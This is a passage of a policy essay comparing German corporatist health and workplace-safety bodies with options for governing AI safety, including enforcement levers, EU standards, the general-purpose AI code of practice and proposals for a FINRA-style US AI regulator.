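Hecken counted bringing the committee out of the "corner of darkness" among his greatest successes. Anyone can now watch its sessions by livestream. Optendrenk also argued in her first months in office that acceptance depends on transparency (vdek interview, *Nur mit Transparenz kann man auch Akzeptanz schaffen*, 2026).

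The working group and the subcommittee settle most of the text in closed meetings before the livestreamed vote and final statements. In 2012, nine out of ten votes were unanimous. Viewers learn who won but rarely what the losing side gave up or received in return.

The subcommittees have defensible reasons to meet in private. Delegates who negotiate in public find it hard to retreat from a position that their own members applauded, and companies submit confidential data. Full publicity might also push the real bargaining into telephone calls, which would exclude the patient representatives who can now attend the closed meetings. It is therefore uncertain whether opening the subcommittees would help. A less risky reform would be to publish successive drafts and mark which organisation proposed each change. This would keep the discussions private but make it much harder for a developer to insert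 an exemption unnoticed.

German law also requires external experts who work for IQWiG to disclose their ties to interest groups and companies, especially in the drug and device industries, including the kind and amount of any payments. Disclosure can reveal hidden interests, but it does not help against a bench whose members hold their seats because of interests everybody knows. For AI, disclosure would matter most for the academics and consultants who advise the body, since developers fund a good deal of their research and can give them free access to models.

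### The thirteenth vote

Deadlock usually takes the form of delay, such as one side asking for another study or a subject staying on the list for years, and seldom of a tied vote. Open deadlock is also uncommon outside the committee, where insurers and providers negotiate directly. The insurers' association counted 79 decisions that the law required in 2012, excluding the committee and long-term care. The parties agreed on 74 by themselves, they needed an arbitration procedure for four, and the ministry stepped in to decide one (GKV-Spitzenverband).

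How much a deadlock matters to a bench depends on what applies in the meantime. Under the German defaults, delaying a decision on a disputed method suits the hospitals when the method is used in hospitals, and the insurers when it is used in doctors' practices. The insurers complained in 2013 that recent reforms had made this worse. They said that the higher majority for excluding treatments and the reallocation of votes by subject set individual benches against each other and made it harder to deal with hospitals and practices together. They had an obvious interest in easier exclusions, but they were right that requiring nine votes for an exclusion helps whoever benefits from existing practice.

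The chair's vote can break a tie in the committee, but Hecken did not want to rely on it. He warned that self-governance would become absurd if this thirteenth vote settled everything, because he saw the capacity for consensus as its defining feature. He told Presseagentur Gesundheit that his greatest challenge had been to build enough authority to steer members whose interests very often conflicted, sometimes with "a certain verbal radicalism". He saw bringing people along as crucial to holding the organisation together.

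One can object that the consensus depends on the casting vote, even though nobody wants to use it. A hospital federation that expects to lose a vote seven to six has good reason to compromise. It would have less reason in a body where nobody could outvote it, as the years of blocked decisions at gematik suggest.

Hecken's argument still holds in the extreme case. If the benches disagreed on everything, the three impartial members would write all the rules, and the ten others would in effect be lobbyists. Self-governance would then lose the expertise and willingness to comply that justify it. A legislature would do better to set up an ordinary agency, whose head at least answers to a minister.

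An AI body could easily deadlock. Its benches would not have a century of bargaining behind them, and its five developers would be competing with each other while they negotiated. A rule that blocks one developer's release might split the developer bench, which would make a majority easier to find, or unite it against any rule that could hit the next company. There may also be little room to compromise on the most important questions, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release. Hospitals and insurers can settle on a minimum of 25 newborns when one side wants 20 and the other 30. The closest equivalent for a model may be a limited release to vetted users.

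The statute can make deadlock expensive for developers, who hold the information. If the most dangerous models have to wait for the body's approval, developers lose money every week they delay and will produce the test results sooner. Their customers also lose from the delay and will press them to hurry. Ordinary models can stay on the market during the assessment, which gives developers a reason to delay, so a developer that is slow to answer questions should lose the right to sell until it has answered.

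These pressures could also lead both benches to approve a model hastily because both want it. The impartial members therefore matter more on an AI body than in Germany, and they would need the right, which their German colleagues lack, to refer a decision to the supervising agency for a review of its substance even when both benches agree. This would go against the view of Germany's highest social court that ministers should leave the content of rules to self-governance, but the court was considering payers and providers who bear the consequences of their own rules.

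The body should also publish each year the share of its decisions settled by the impartial members' votes. In Germany, that share was between 7 and 10 percent in 2012. If it rose above half for AI and stayed there, parliament would know that the benches were no longer governing and could give the job to an agency.

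## How the rules are enforced

The Federal Joint Committee leaves most enforcement to the sickness funds, which can refuse to pay. A doctor who prescribes a drug that the committee has excluded may have to refund its price to the patient's fund. A hospital that performs an operation without permission gets no money for it. The funds insure almost 90% of the population, so few providers could make up the loss with other patients.

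### A forecast every August

Minimum volumes have the most elaborate procedure, described in G-BA's *Mindestmengenregelungen* (2026). By 7 August each year, a hospital must send the funds' associations in its state a forecast that it will reach the minimum in the next calendar year. It also reports its case counts for the previous calendar year and for the twelve months up to the end of June. If it reached the minimum in the previous calendar year, the forecast normally counts as justified. A hospital that fell short can cite a change, such as a newly hired surgeon, but must attach documents. A hospital cannot use staff changes or building work as its only explanation for a shortfall two years in a row.

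The funds have until 7 October to answer the hospital's forecast. If they have substantial and well-founded doubts about it, they must jointly refute it in a single formal notice. The hospital can sue, but a lawsuit no longer suspends the notice.

Suppose a hospital wants to operate on the oesophagus in 2027, which requires at least 26 cases a year. It had 22 cases in 2025 but 27 between July 2025 and June 2026. The later count supports its forecast that it will meet the minimum, and the health insurance funds would need a concrete reason to reject that forecast, for example that the only experienced surgeon has left.

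A hospital whose forecast fails may not offer the operation and has no right to payment if it operates anyway. The exceptions are emergencies and patients whom doctors could not safely move to another hospital. A state can also exempt a hospital if the insurers agree, but that condition is part of the dispute before the constitutional court. A hospital that is new to an operation must tell the insurers in advance and perform the first one within six months of its planned start. In the following twelve months, it must reach at least half of the minimum that applies in its second year, or it loses permission.

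An AI body could easily adopt the rule about excuses. A developer that missed a security requirement because its security chief left should not be able to give the same reason a year later. The concession to newcomers would work badly for AI developers, because surgeons need patients to gain experience, but a new developer doesn't become safer by leaving its model weights only partly protected.

### Years below the minimum

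The first minimum procedure volumes took effect in 2004, but many hospitals that fell short of them kept performing the procedures. Werner de Cruppé and colleagues reviewed hospitals' quality reports for 2004 to 2010 and found little sign that the rules had moved patients to busier hospitals.

The law already allowed the funds to withhold payment in those years. But a fund had to contest the bill after the operation, and the hospital could answer that it had expected more patients that year. The funds probably saw little to gain from such disputes, especially when the patient had recovered.

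The yearly forecast moved the decision to before the operation. At first the funds could let a doubtful forecast pass, but they have had to refute such forecasts since those for 2023. That year, the minimum for oesophagus operations rose from 10 to 26. According to WIdO's *Qualitätsmonitor zeigt deutliche Konzentration bei Speiseröhren-OPs nach Anhebung der Mindestmenge*, hospitals with fewer than 26 cases treated 42 percent of these patients in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. WIdO, the AOK's research institute, based these figures on the hospitals' own reports.

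The institute's later *Qualitätsmonitor* (2026) reports that the share was 15 percent in 2024, or about 600 operations. It also compares four kinds of surgery before and after the committee introduced or raised a minimum.

| Operation | Hospitals in 2020 | Hospitals in 2024 | Average cases per hospital, 2020 | Average cases per hospital, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 271 | 134 | 17 | 31 |
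| Pancreas | 479 | 364 | 26 | 33 |
| Lung cancer | 372 | 294 | 49 | 71 |
| Breast cancer | 575 | 449 | 122 | 166 |

The largest change came in surgery on the oesophagus, where the minimum had more than doubled. In Westphalia-Lippe, part of Germany's most populous state, the number of hospitals performing it fell from 40 to 17 (AOK 2026). Stricter checks and the higher minimum started in the same year, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Some hospitals had also stopped earlier. The national share of patients in hospitals with fewer than 26 cases fell from 54 percent in 2020 to 42 percent in 2022, perhaps because hospitals knew that the increase was coming.

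Not all of the 600 operations in 2024 count as violations. A hospital can make a reasonable forecast and then get fewer patients than it expected, and newcomers need only half the minimum. The figures also show only where surgeons operated, so other data are needed to find out whether more patients survived.

Knee replacement went differently because the minimum stayed at 50 a year. AOK (2020) counted 934 permitted sites for 2021, 23 fewer than the year before, and AOK (2024) counted 892 for 2025, a loss of 65 sites in five years. Another 71 sites dropped out for 2026 alone, 55 of them in North Rhine-Westphalia. Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *Vorgaben des G-BA zeigen Wirkung* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to that state's hospital reform, which attached binding quality requirements to certain services. The committee's own minimum will be tested in 2028, when it doubles.

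The minimum number of pancreas operations rose from 15 to 20 in 2025, and the number of permitted sites fell from 327 that year to 286 in 2026. New minimums for bowel cancer apply in 2027. AOK-Bundesverband's *Online-Karte der AOK zeigt erstmals Effekte neuer Mindestmengen für Darmkrebs-Operationen* (2026) lists 652 hospitals that may operate on colon cancer and 456 that may operate on rectal cancer.

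A founding statute for an AI body should require someone to check developers before release and to act on serious doubts. The German experience up to 2022 suggests that an agency or a customer often won't object if the statute merely permits it.

### The cost of proving it

Hospitals complain that they spend too much time documenting their work. At a hospital summit in September 2026, the head of the German Hospital Federation criticised "costly regulations", according to AOK-Bundesverband's *Reimann zum Krankhausgipfel* (2026). The insurers replied that they were open to removing unnecessary bureaucracy, but that hospitals still had to meet the requirements for staff, experience and equipment.

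The government is preparing a law to cut paperwork in health care. Under its "once only" principle, providers would record data once and send them to a central office, which would make them available to everyone involved. Karin Maag, the impartial member responsible for quality assurance, responded for the committee at its quality conference (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *GBA*, 26 November 2026). She warned that some data flows might stop working and that the law must not make the committee's work harder. She thinks quality assurance has been getting both leaner and more effective.

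Hospitals have an interest in fewer rules, and Maag has an interest in keeping her data. The complaint is fair for some subjects, such as the abandoned project on hospital discharges, but weaker for minimum volumes. Hospitals already code every operation for billing, and the committee supplies a specification for software that counts the codes.

AI safety rules will differ in the same way. Developers keep records of who has access to their model weights and how much computing power each training run uses, so a body could ask for these records without creating much work. A written justification of every design decision would take far more work and be harder to check.

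### Insurers who write safety rules

Germany has a second corporatist safety system that does not depend on refusing payment. Employers must insure their workers against work accidents and occupational diseases, mostly with a *Berufsgenossenschaft*, a public insurer for their branch of industry. The law assigns each firm to an insurer, which it cannot leave. The system dates from 1884, and employers pay all the premiums.

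Employers and employees govern these insurers together, normally with equal numbers of seats. At BG ETEM, which covers the energy, textile, electrical and media industries, two people alternate as chair of the board, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*. There are no impartial members. If a vote is tied, the members discuss the motion again, and a second tie defeats it. This would likely cause deadlock in the Federal Joint Committee, but here both sides gain from preventing accidents, since workers avoid injuries and employers, who pay for them, save money.

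The insurers' assemblies adopt accident prevention regulations, which bind every member firm and its workers. A regulation takes effect only if the federal labour ministry approves it, whereas a directive of the Federal Joint Committee takes effect unless the health ministry objects. Since 2008, the insurers have been allowed to write these regulations only where they are necessary and state law leaves a gap.

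The insurers employ their own inspectors, who may enter a workplace, examine machines and documents, and order changes. If workers are in immediate danger, an inspector can order a firm to act at once. Breaking a prevention rule can bring a fine of up to 10,000 euros. State labour inspectors also check firms, and since 2026 the law has required them to visit at least 5 percent of firms a year. At that rate, a firm would be visited once in twenty years on average, so the system also has to rely on other incentives.

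Accident insurers enforce the rules mainly through the premium, which depends on the firm's wage bill and the danger of its trade. They then add surcharges or grant rebates according to the firm's own accidents. The average premium in 2024 was 1.09 euros per 100 euros of wages, according to *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025), a report in the occupational medicine journal ASU. At that rate, a firm with a wage bill of 5 million euros would pay 54,500 euros, and a 10 percent surcharge would add 5,450 euros. Avoiding that surcharge may cover the cost of a guard rail, but not of a new production line.

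Old accidents also make premiums a less clear signal of current safety. SVLFG (2026), the insurer for farming, reminded its members that fewer accidents do not automatically mean lower premiums, because the cost depends on how severe the injuries are. In its last financial year it granted 1,066 new accident pensions and was paying 60,926 in total, so farmers are mostly paying for accidents from earlier decades.

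### What the accident figures can prove

The risk of an accident at work keeps falling. In 2024 there were 20.61 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers, 2.3 percent fewer than in 2023. Published totals for 2024 depend on how accidents are counted. Fiedler (2025), in *Weniger Arbeitsunfälle und sinkendes Unfallrisiko*, gives 712,257 reportable accidents, and DGUV's *Meldepflichtige Arbeitsunfälle*, a table from the insurers' umbrella association, gives 754,660. Both counts fell by just under 4 percent. For 2025, Pappelbaum (2026), in *Sicherheit und Gesundheit als Resilienzfaktor*, reports a provisional 730,598, a further decline if compared with the larger 2024 count.

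The fall in accidents may not be due to the insurers, since an economy that moves from factories and building sites to offices has fewer accidents under any system. Machines have also become safer, partly because of European product law. Britain, where a state agency writes and enforces the rules, has one of the lowest rates of fatal accidents at work in Europe.

Figures from a single sector avoid part of this problem. Members of BGW, which insures health and welfare services, reported about 79,000 accidents in both 2021 and 2025, although they employed 8 percent more full-time workers in 2025 (BGW 2026). The rate fell from 15.2 to 14.0 per 1,000 full-time workers, but it fell, rose and fell again over that period. Those years also include the pandemic, which changed how people in this sector worked.

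The system has kept employers and workers adopting common safety rules for a very long time, with inspectors whom the employers pay for. Accidents have not risen under it, but how many it has prevented is unknown. Rebates for having few accidents can also tempt firms not to report them, so part of any decline may reflect underreporting.

Deaths are even harder to interpret. At BG ETEM, the accident rate fell by 5.8 percent in 2025, but deaths at work rose from 22 to 28, an increase that may be due to chance. If an insurer with thousands of accidents a year cannot identify a trend from its deaths, an insurer of AI developers could learn little from a few years without a catastrophe.

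### What employers and unions agree on about AI

The partners in German workplace safety have already negotiated a joint position on AI. The Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, KAN, brings together employers, employees, the federal and state governments, and the accident insurers. It represents them towards the bodies that write technical standards. KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), a position paper from May of that year, makes seven demands of the committees working on AI. Four of them bear on safety generally:

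- Risk management should protect the people who may be hurt, as it does for machinery. KAN rejects the approach of ISO 31000, a general standard in which an organisation manages risks to itself and may accept some for the sake of a gain.
- Decisions by AI that may affect workers' safety or health should be explainable "to a reasonable degree".
- Established methods for the safety of technical systems should also apply to AI, with adaptations. KAN concedes that these methods cannot yet describe and evaluate every AI process.
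- A wrong decision by an AI component must not make the whole product unsafe. If the risk becomes too high, the system must switch to a safe state.

The demand about risk management is the most useful one for an AI body, because a developer that follows ISO 31000 could treat a dangerous release as a business risk worth taking. Under KAN's approach, the developer would have to start with the people the release could harm, including those who are not its customers.

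Agreement was easier because the paper has no legal force and sets no numbers. Employers and unions can both accept a reasonable degree of explanation and later disagree about what is reasonable. Also, no developer of general-purpose models had a seat of its own. The employers in KAN mostly buy AI or build it into machines, so they can support strict duties for its suppliers. KAN wants the standards under the EU's AI Act to address mainly the providers of AI systems, and to cover operators and users only within the Act's narrow limits.

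The parties also want standards to stay largely out of the design of work, where the state and the accident insurers already make the rules. There are good legal reasons for this, since the EU sets only minimum requirements for safety at work. But one would also expect this position from organisations that would lose influence if a standards committee took over.

The demand for a safe state would be difficult to meet for the most capable models. A metal press is safe when it stops, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may cause the damage that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Someone would have to define a safe state for each important use, and customers who know their own systems could do this better than developers.

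### Who could refuse to pay for AI

No buyer of AI has the leverage over developers that the sickness funds have over health care providers. A developer has millions of subscribers and many thousands of business customers, so losing one of them over a failed safety test will hardly affect it.

A legislature could still copy the German sanction and rule that developers have no claim to payment for a model that breaks a binding standard, so customers would keep their money or get it back. This could hurt a developer with large business contracts, because a bank that spent 20 million euros on a model has a strong reason to ask for a refund. It would have little effect on free services or on a developer funded by investors. The early years of minimum volumes suggest that many customers would not bother to claim, so refunds should be automatic once the supervising agency finds a violation.

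The other levers each replace part of what the funds can do.

Governments could make the body's standards a condition of public contracts. In the United States, cloud providers that want federal business have to pass the security checks of a programme called FedRAMP. Using contracts this way needs little new law, but it reaches only developers that want to sell to the state. A developer could also build a compliant version for the government and sell a different one to everybody else.

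Conditions of market access reach further. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check, both of which were cheap to add. In 2024 Meta did not release a new image-and-text model in the EU because it considered European rules too unpredictable. A hospital in Cologne cannot move abroad to avoid a minimum volume rule, but a developer can skip a market and may do so if meeting the standard costs more than the market is worth. A body for the whole EU would have much more leverage than a German one.

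Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can have a model withdrawn from the market. But a fine comes after the violation, and a company in a close race may regard it as a cost of staying ahead. Requiring permission in advance would work better for the most dangerous models, as it has for hospitals since the health insurance funds began checking their forecasts.

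Compulsory insurance is the enforcement method closest to the German accident insurance system. Ordinary liability insurers can exclude AI from their policies, but a public insurer on the German model would have to accept every developer, and developers could not opt out. The insurer would compensate victims regardless of fault, employ inspectors and charge riskier developers higher premiums.

Pooling the risk can weaken a developer's incentive to test for safety. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer 20 million euros but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing 50 billion euros. The expected damage is 50 million euros, so a developer that had to bear all of it, and could, would run the test. In a pool of five developers with equal premiums, its share is only 10 million euros, so it saves money by skipping the test. The other four bear the remaining 40 million and have good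 reason to want strict inspectors and a surcharge for any developer that skips tests. Mutual insurance thus gives rivals an interest in each other's safety that they otherwise lack, but only if someone can see what each of them does.

Premiums would have to depend on inspections and test results instead of past accidents, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate from. The state would still have to cover damage above some amount. In return for the premiums German employers pay, injured workers generally cannot sue them, although the insurer can recover its costs from an employer who was grossly negligent. Developers would ask for similar protection, and a legislature should keep at least the exception for gross negligence.

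In AI, the closest equivalent to the funds' refusal to pay is withholding computing power. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and few companies design, make or rent them out. A law could forbid the operators of large data centres from selling more than a fixed amount of computing power to a developer without a certificate from the body. Like the funds, these operators are few and control something developers cannot do without.

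Several cloud providers also build models, however. Google would have to cut off its own researchers, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to cut off developers they have invested in. A developer can also own its data centres or spread its purchases over several providers. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, the body would have to adjust the amount regularly. The state would need inspectors to count chips and check large training runs, so this lever saves less public effort than it first seems to.

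### Developers abroad, downloadable weights and models in the lab

German enforcement works on providers that have a fixed address, send bills and treat patients on the premises. Some AI developers lack one or more of these features.

| Lever | Developer abroad | Weights that anyone can download | Model used only inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim to payment | Works for customers in the country | Hardly works | Does not work |
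| Public contracts | Work if the developer wants them | Hardly work | Work only if the contract covers the lab |
| Market access | Works if the market is large enough | Works only before release | Mostly does not work |
| Compulsory insurance | Works as a condition of market access | Works if the developer pays before release | Works if inspectors may enter |
| Computing power | Works only with the help of the state that controls the chips | Works before release and against large-scale use | Works unless the lab owns its data centres |

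The practical way to enforce the rules against a foreign developer is to place legal duties on someone within the jurisdiction. The AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so the authorities at least have someone to contact. A national body could also forbid banks, hospitals and public authorities to use a model without its approval. These institutions would pay the fine for a violation, so they would press the developer to comply. This would protect the country's own systems from an unreliable model, but it would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the same model to attack them.

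Enforcement methods that depend on a continuing relationship do not work for models with downloadable weights. People who run a copy on their own computers pay the developer nothing, and an order to withdraw the model does not delete the copies. The model also cannot be put into KAN's safe state, because no one can switch off every copy. The body would have to decide before release, and only the country where the developer works can reliably enforce that decision. After release, the body can still act against companies that host the model for others, which would limit large-scale use but not use by a small group with its own machines.

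Insurance could work for models with downloadable weights if the developer paid a single premium at release. The farm insurer is still paying pensions for accidents that happened decades ago, and harm from these models could also appear long after the developer has lost interest in them or gone out of business. The premium would cover part of that harm, but it would be a heavy burden for universities and small companies, so it should apply only to models whose abilities the body considers dangerous.

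Withholding payment or market access, as in health care, cannot work for models that a developer uses only in its own lab, because these models have no customers and are not on the market. The accident insurers' approach fits better because their inspectors examine how a firm works, whether or not it has sold anything. An inspector of an AI lab could check who has access to a new model, what the model may do without a person's approval, and whether staff can shut it down.

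Inspectors would see trade secrets and security plans, so the insurer or a public agency should employ them directly and keep their findings from rival developers on its board. They would also need the power to order an immediate halt, as their German counterparts can when workers are in immediate danger. Such an order would immediately disrupt a lab that used a model to write most of its code, even if the model had never earned any revenue.

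## Other arrangements for setting AI safety standards

No country has put a corporatist body in charge of AI safety. Europe relies on private standards organisations and, for general-purpose models, on a code of practice drafted by independent experts. American officials and executives have discussed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA. Some legislators want to license private companies to check developers, and a coalition of American groups wants the government to write the standards itself.

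### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act imposes general requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. For instance, the systems must be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee them. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn these requirements into technical standards through their joint committee 21. The European Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards in ten fields.

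Companies, interest groups, consumers and authorities can all help write AI standards, and they decide by consensus, according to *AI standardisation* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that takes part in the work. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. But if a product meets the standard, the authorities presume that it also meets the legal requirements, whereas companies that don't follow the standard have to show compliance from the general wording of the law. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, therefore calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

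National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on the finished text. Since a 2022 reform, only bodies from the EU and its closest partner states may decide on standards the Commission requests. An American developer has no vote, but its European subsidiary can send experts to the drafting groups.

The law does not assign seats in those groups. Experts take part if somebody pays for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of joint committee 21 in early 2025, 55 percent of whom worked for companies or consultancies. That share does not give companies control, because consensus protects minorities better than majority voting and some consultants may have public clients. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also dealt with a complaint from people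 who had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts.

CEN and CENELEC answer that no European work on AI standards has ever drawn wider participation, and they have set up a task group on inclusiveness. Around 200 people registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which took part itself. Still, a union with one expert at a meeting of 200 is in a much weaker position than the German sickness funds, which hold five of 13 votes.

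The organisations missed their deadline of August 2025. In October their technical boards adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out:

- A small group of experts who were already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts.
- The working groups would then see these drafts for final comments, and a public consultation would follow.
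- If the consultation went well, the organisations would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

They hoped to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. The German committee's longest statutory limit for assessing a treatment is three years. The emergency measures save time at the stage where outsiders have most say. If a consumer group's objection must wait for the next version, it does not change the current one. An AI body under pressure would be tempted to save time in the same way.

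Once a standard is finished, the European Commission reviews whether it reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*, and the standard gains the presumption of conformity only when it is referenced in the EU's Official Journal. At the Copenhagen plenary, the Commission urged the committee to deliver the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The Commission also proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028.

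Until the standards exist, companies decide what the law requires. Each documents why it considers its system accurate enough, and courts may later treat that documentation as the best available guide. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* calls this standard-setting by the regulated companies, and cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. The Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard fixed an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the administration forced it to stop. A standard alone might not have been enough, because someone would also have had to measure the errors.

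The article attributes the gap partly to a shortage of people who understand both law and AI testing, to money, and to companies' interest in loose wording. In its most instructive example, the AI Act requires systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. If people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system, somebody has to decide which requirement to relax. This is the kind of value choice parliament should make, and adding engineers to the committee would not settle it.

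The standards also rest mainly on the participating experts' consensus about good practice. On the German scale for evidence on treatments, consensus conferences without supporting studies are in the lowest grade. Relying on consensus is acceptable for a standard on record-keeping, but much less so for one on whether a safeguard works.

### A code of practice in nine months

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a faster procedure. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts of a code of practice between November 2024 and March 2025. More than 1,000 participants could comment, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants did not vote, and the chairs decided which comments to accept. The Commission and the member states then judged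 whether the code was adequate.

The code came out on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting and about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and normally let outside evaluators test the model too. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

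The work probably went quickly because a few people did the drafting, the Act set a deadline, and the Commission could have written the rules itself if no adequate code had appeared. Corporatist theory considers this threat of intervention necessary, and here it worked without any bargaining between benches.

Most of the leading Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that did not sign must still obey the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

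The drafting had weaknesses that a corporatist body would partly avoid. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and civil society groups complained that they lacked the same access. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of optional ones, and groups that objected could only submit another comment. Developers had no veto either. The chairs resembled the impartial members of the German committee, but they had no benches to mediate between.

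Who chooses the chairs therefore matters even more than in Germany. The AI Office alone chose them, and a Commission that wanted to please developers could choose different chairs next time.

### An industry regulator for AI

FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, investigates its members, decides whether they have broken the rules, and can fine or exclude them. Most brokers practically have to be members, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) normally has 45 days to decide on a rule FINRA proposes and can extend this to at most 240 days. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved.

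*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal, reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar arrangement for AI. Under the plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, an independent regulator would check the safety of leading models and report to the SEC.

The government's own interventions had prompted it. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Within weeks, officials imposed export controls that made Anthropic temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing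 it. Both companies called the moves excessive.

The reported plan comes close to the corporatist idea in one respect, since it would have let AI developers and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks help set safety standards together. It was meant to satisfy both groups. Banks buy AI and suffer when criminals misuse it, so their role would have been somewhat like that of the payer bench in German health care. Nothing in the report indicates that they would have had a fixed number of votes.

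The plan resembled one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a few days earlier. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts on the board and industry funding for staff and computing power. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his recommendations. A critic could take this unusual agreement as a sign that the proposal would require little of them.

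The administration then circulated a draft executive order. Work on it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and the administration does not seem to have issued an order by early December 2026.

Supporters of a FINRA-style regulator for AI mainly argue that it could act quickly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) accepts that the idea looks strange in a newspaper that had recently published a case for abolishing such bodies, but argues that leading AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. FINRA's own rules can take effect within months. But quick approval helps only if somebody proposes a rule, and a regulator run by its industry may prefer not to.

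Mark Thomas supports the FINRA model and proposed it before Hassabis did. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), he nevertheless expects that an industry body without outside pressure would write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a named subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. The German health ministry has a similar power when the Federal Joint Committee fails to act.

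Several other parts of his design correspond to German ones.

| Question | Thomas's AI regulator | Federal Joint Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a majority on the board? | Independent governors, by two or three seats | Neither bench; three impartial members decide disputes |
| Who chooses the independents? | They need majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents | Both sides' associations must agree |
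| Who can stop a candidate? | The supervising agency | A two-thirds majority of parliament's health committee |
| Can the state change a rule? | Yes, within limits | Only if the rule breaks the law or the committee does not correct it in time |
| Who pays? | Providers of computing power, who pass the cost on | Insurers, through a surcharge on treatments |

Customers would have no bench. Developers would elect the industry governors, and companies that deploy models would follow the rules without having a vote. A person from a bank or a hospital could become an independent governor if the developers approved, but would not represent any organisation or have a mandate to defend its interests.

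Thomas's proposal covers enforcement more thoroughly than the German system does. The regulator's staff would examine developers' training data, testing and monitoring, including for models meant for internal use. The German committee has no examiners of its own. Each developer would also name safety officers, who could warn the board directly and could lose a professional licence if they signed a misleading evaluation. These posts would give a formal role to the employees who do the work, a group that corporatist designs tend to leave out.

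His membership rule looks harder to sustain. It would cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained on fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Thomas expects the measure to become outdated and gives the supervisor, not the members, the power to replace it. That seems right, because existing members could otherwise set the membership threshold to suit themselves.

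### Money, secrets and measurement

A few days after the Bloomberg story, three former officials and policy experts wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations. They consider a FINRA-style body reasonable but think the difficulty lies in five questions the proposals leave open.

- **Independence.** Companies would pay the organisation that judges them, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008.
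- **National security.** The body would hold access to every leading model before release, which would make it a prime target for spies.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body with industry funding, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Developers now decide what evaluators may see, release by release, and most people who can test these models work for the developers.
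- **Measurement.** Test results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

Their main recommendation is to separate the writing of safety specifications, the building of shared testing tools, and the evaluation of models. Money from AI companies could pay for the tools but should not pay for the people who define what "safe" means.

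Germany already separates some of these functions, since the assessment institutes review evidence and the committee decides. Funding is also hard to use as a threat, because the surcharge applies by law and no hospital can withhold its share to punish an unwelcome rule. The Council proposal, however, would exclude any company influence on the specifications, so it is presumably incompatible with giving developers five votes on them. A corporatist could reply that payers can see and oppose influence exercised through an open vote, whereas influence through funding is harder to detect. This is convincing only if the payers understand what they are voting on.

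The measurement problem would remain under any funding rule. A Just Security article on the June executive order points out that some test results are much harder to dispute than others. A model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, but people can argue at length about whether its answers would help someone build a biological weapon. The order therefore concentrates on cyber capabilities. It directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified benchmark and decide which results make a model subject to the framework.

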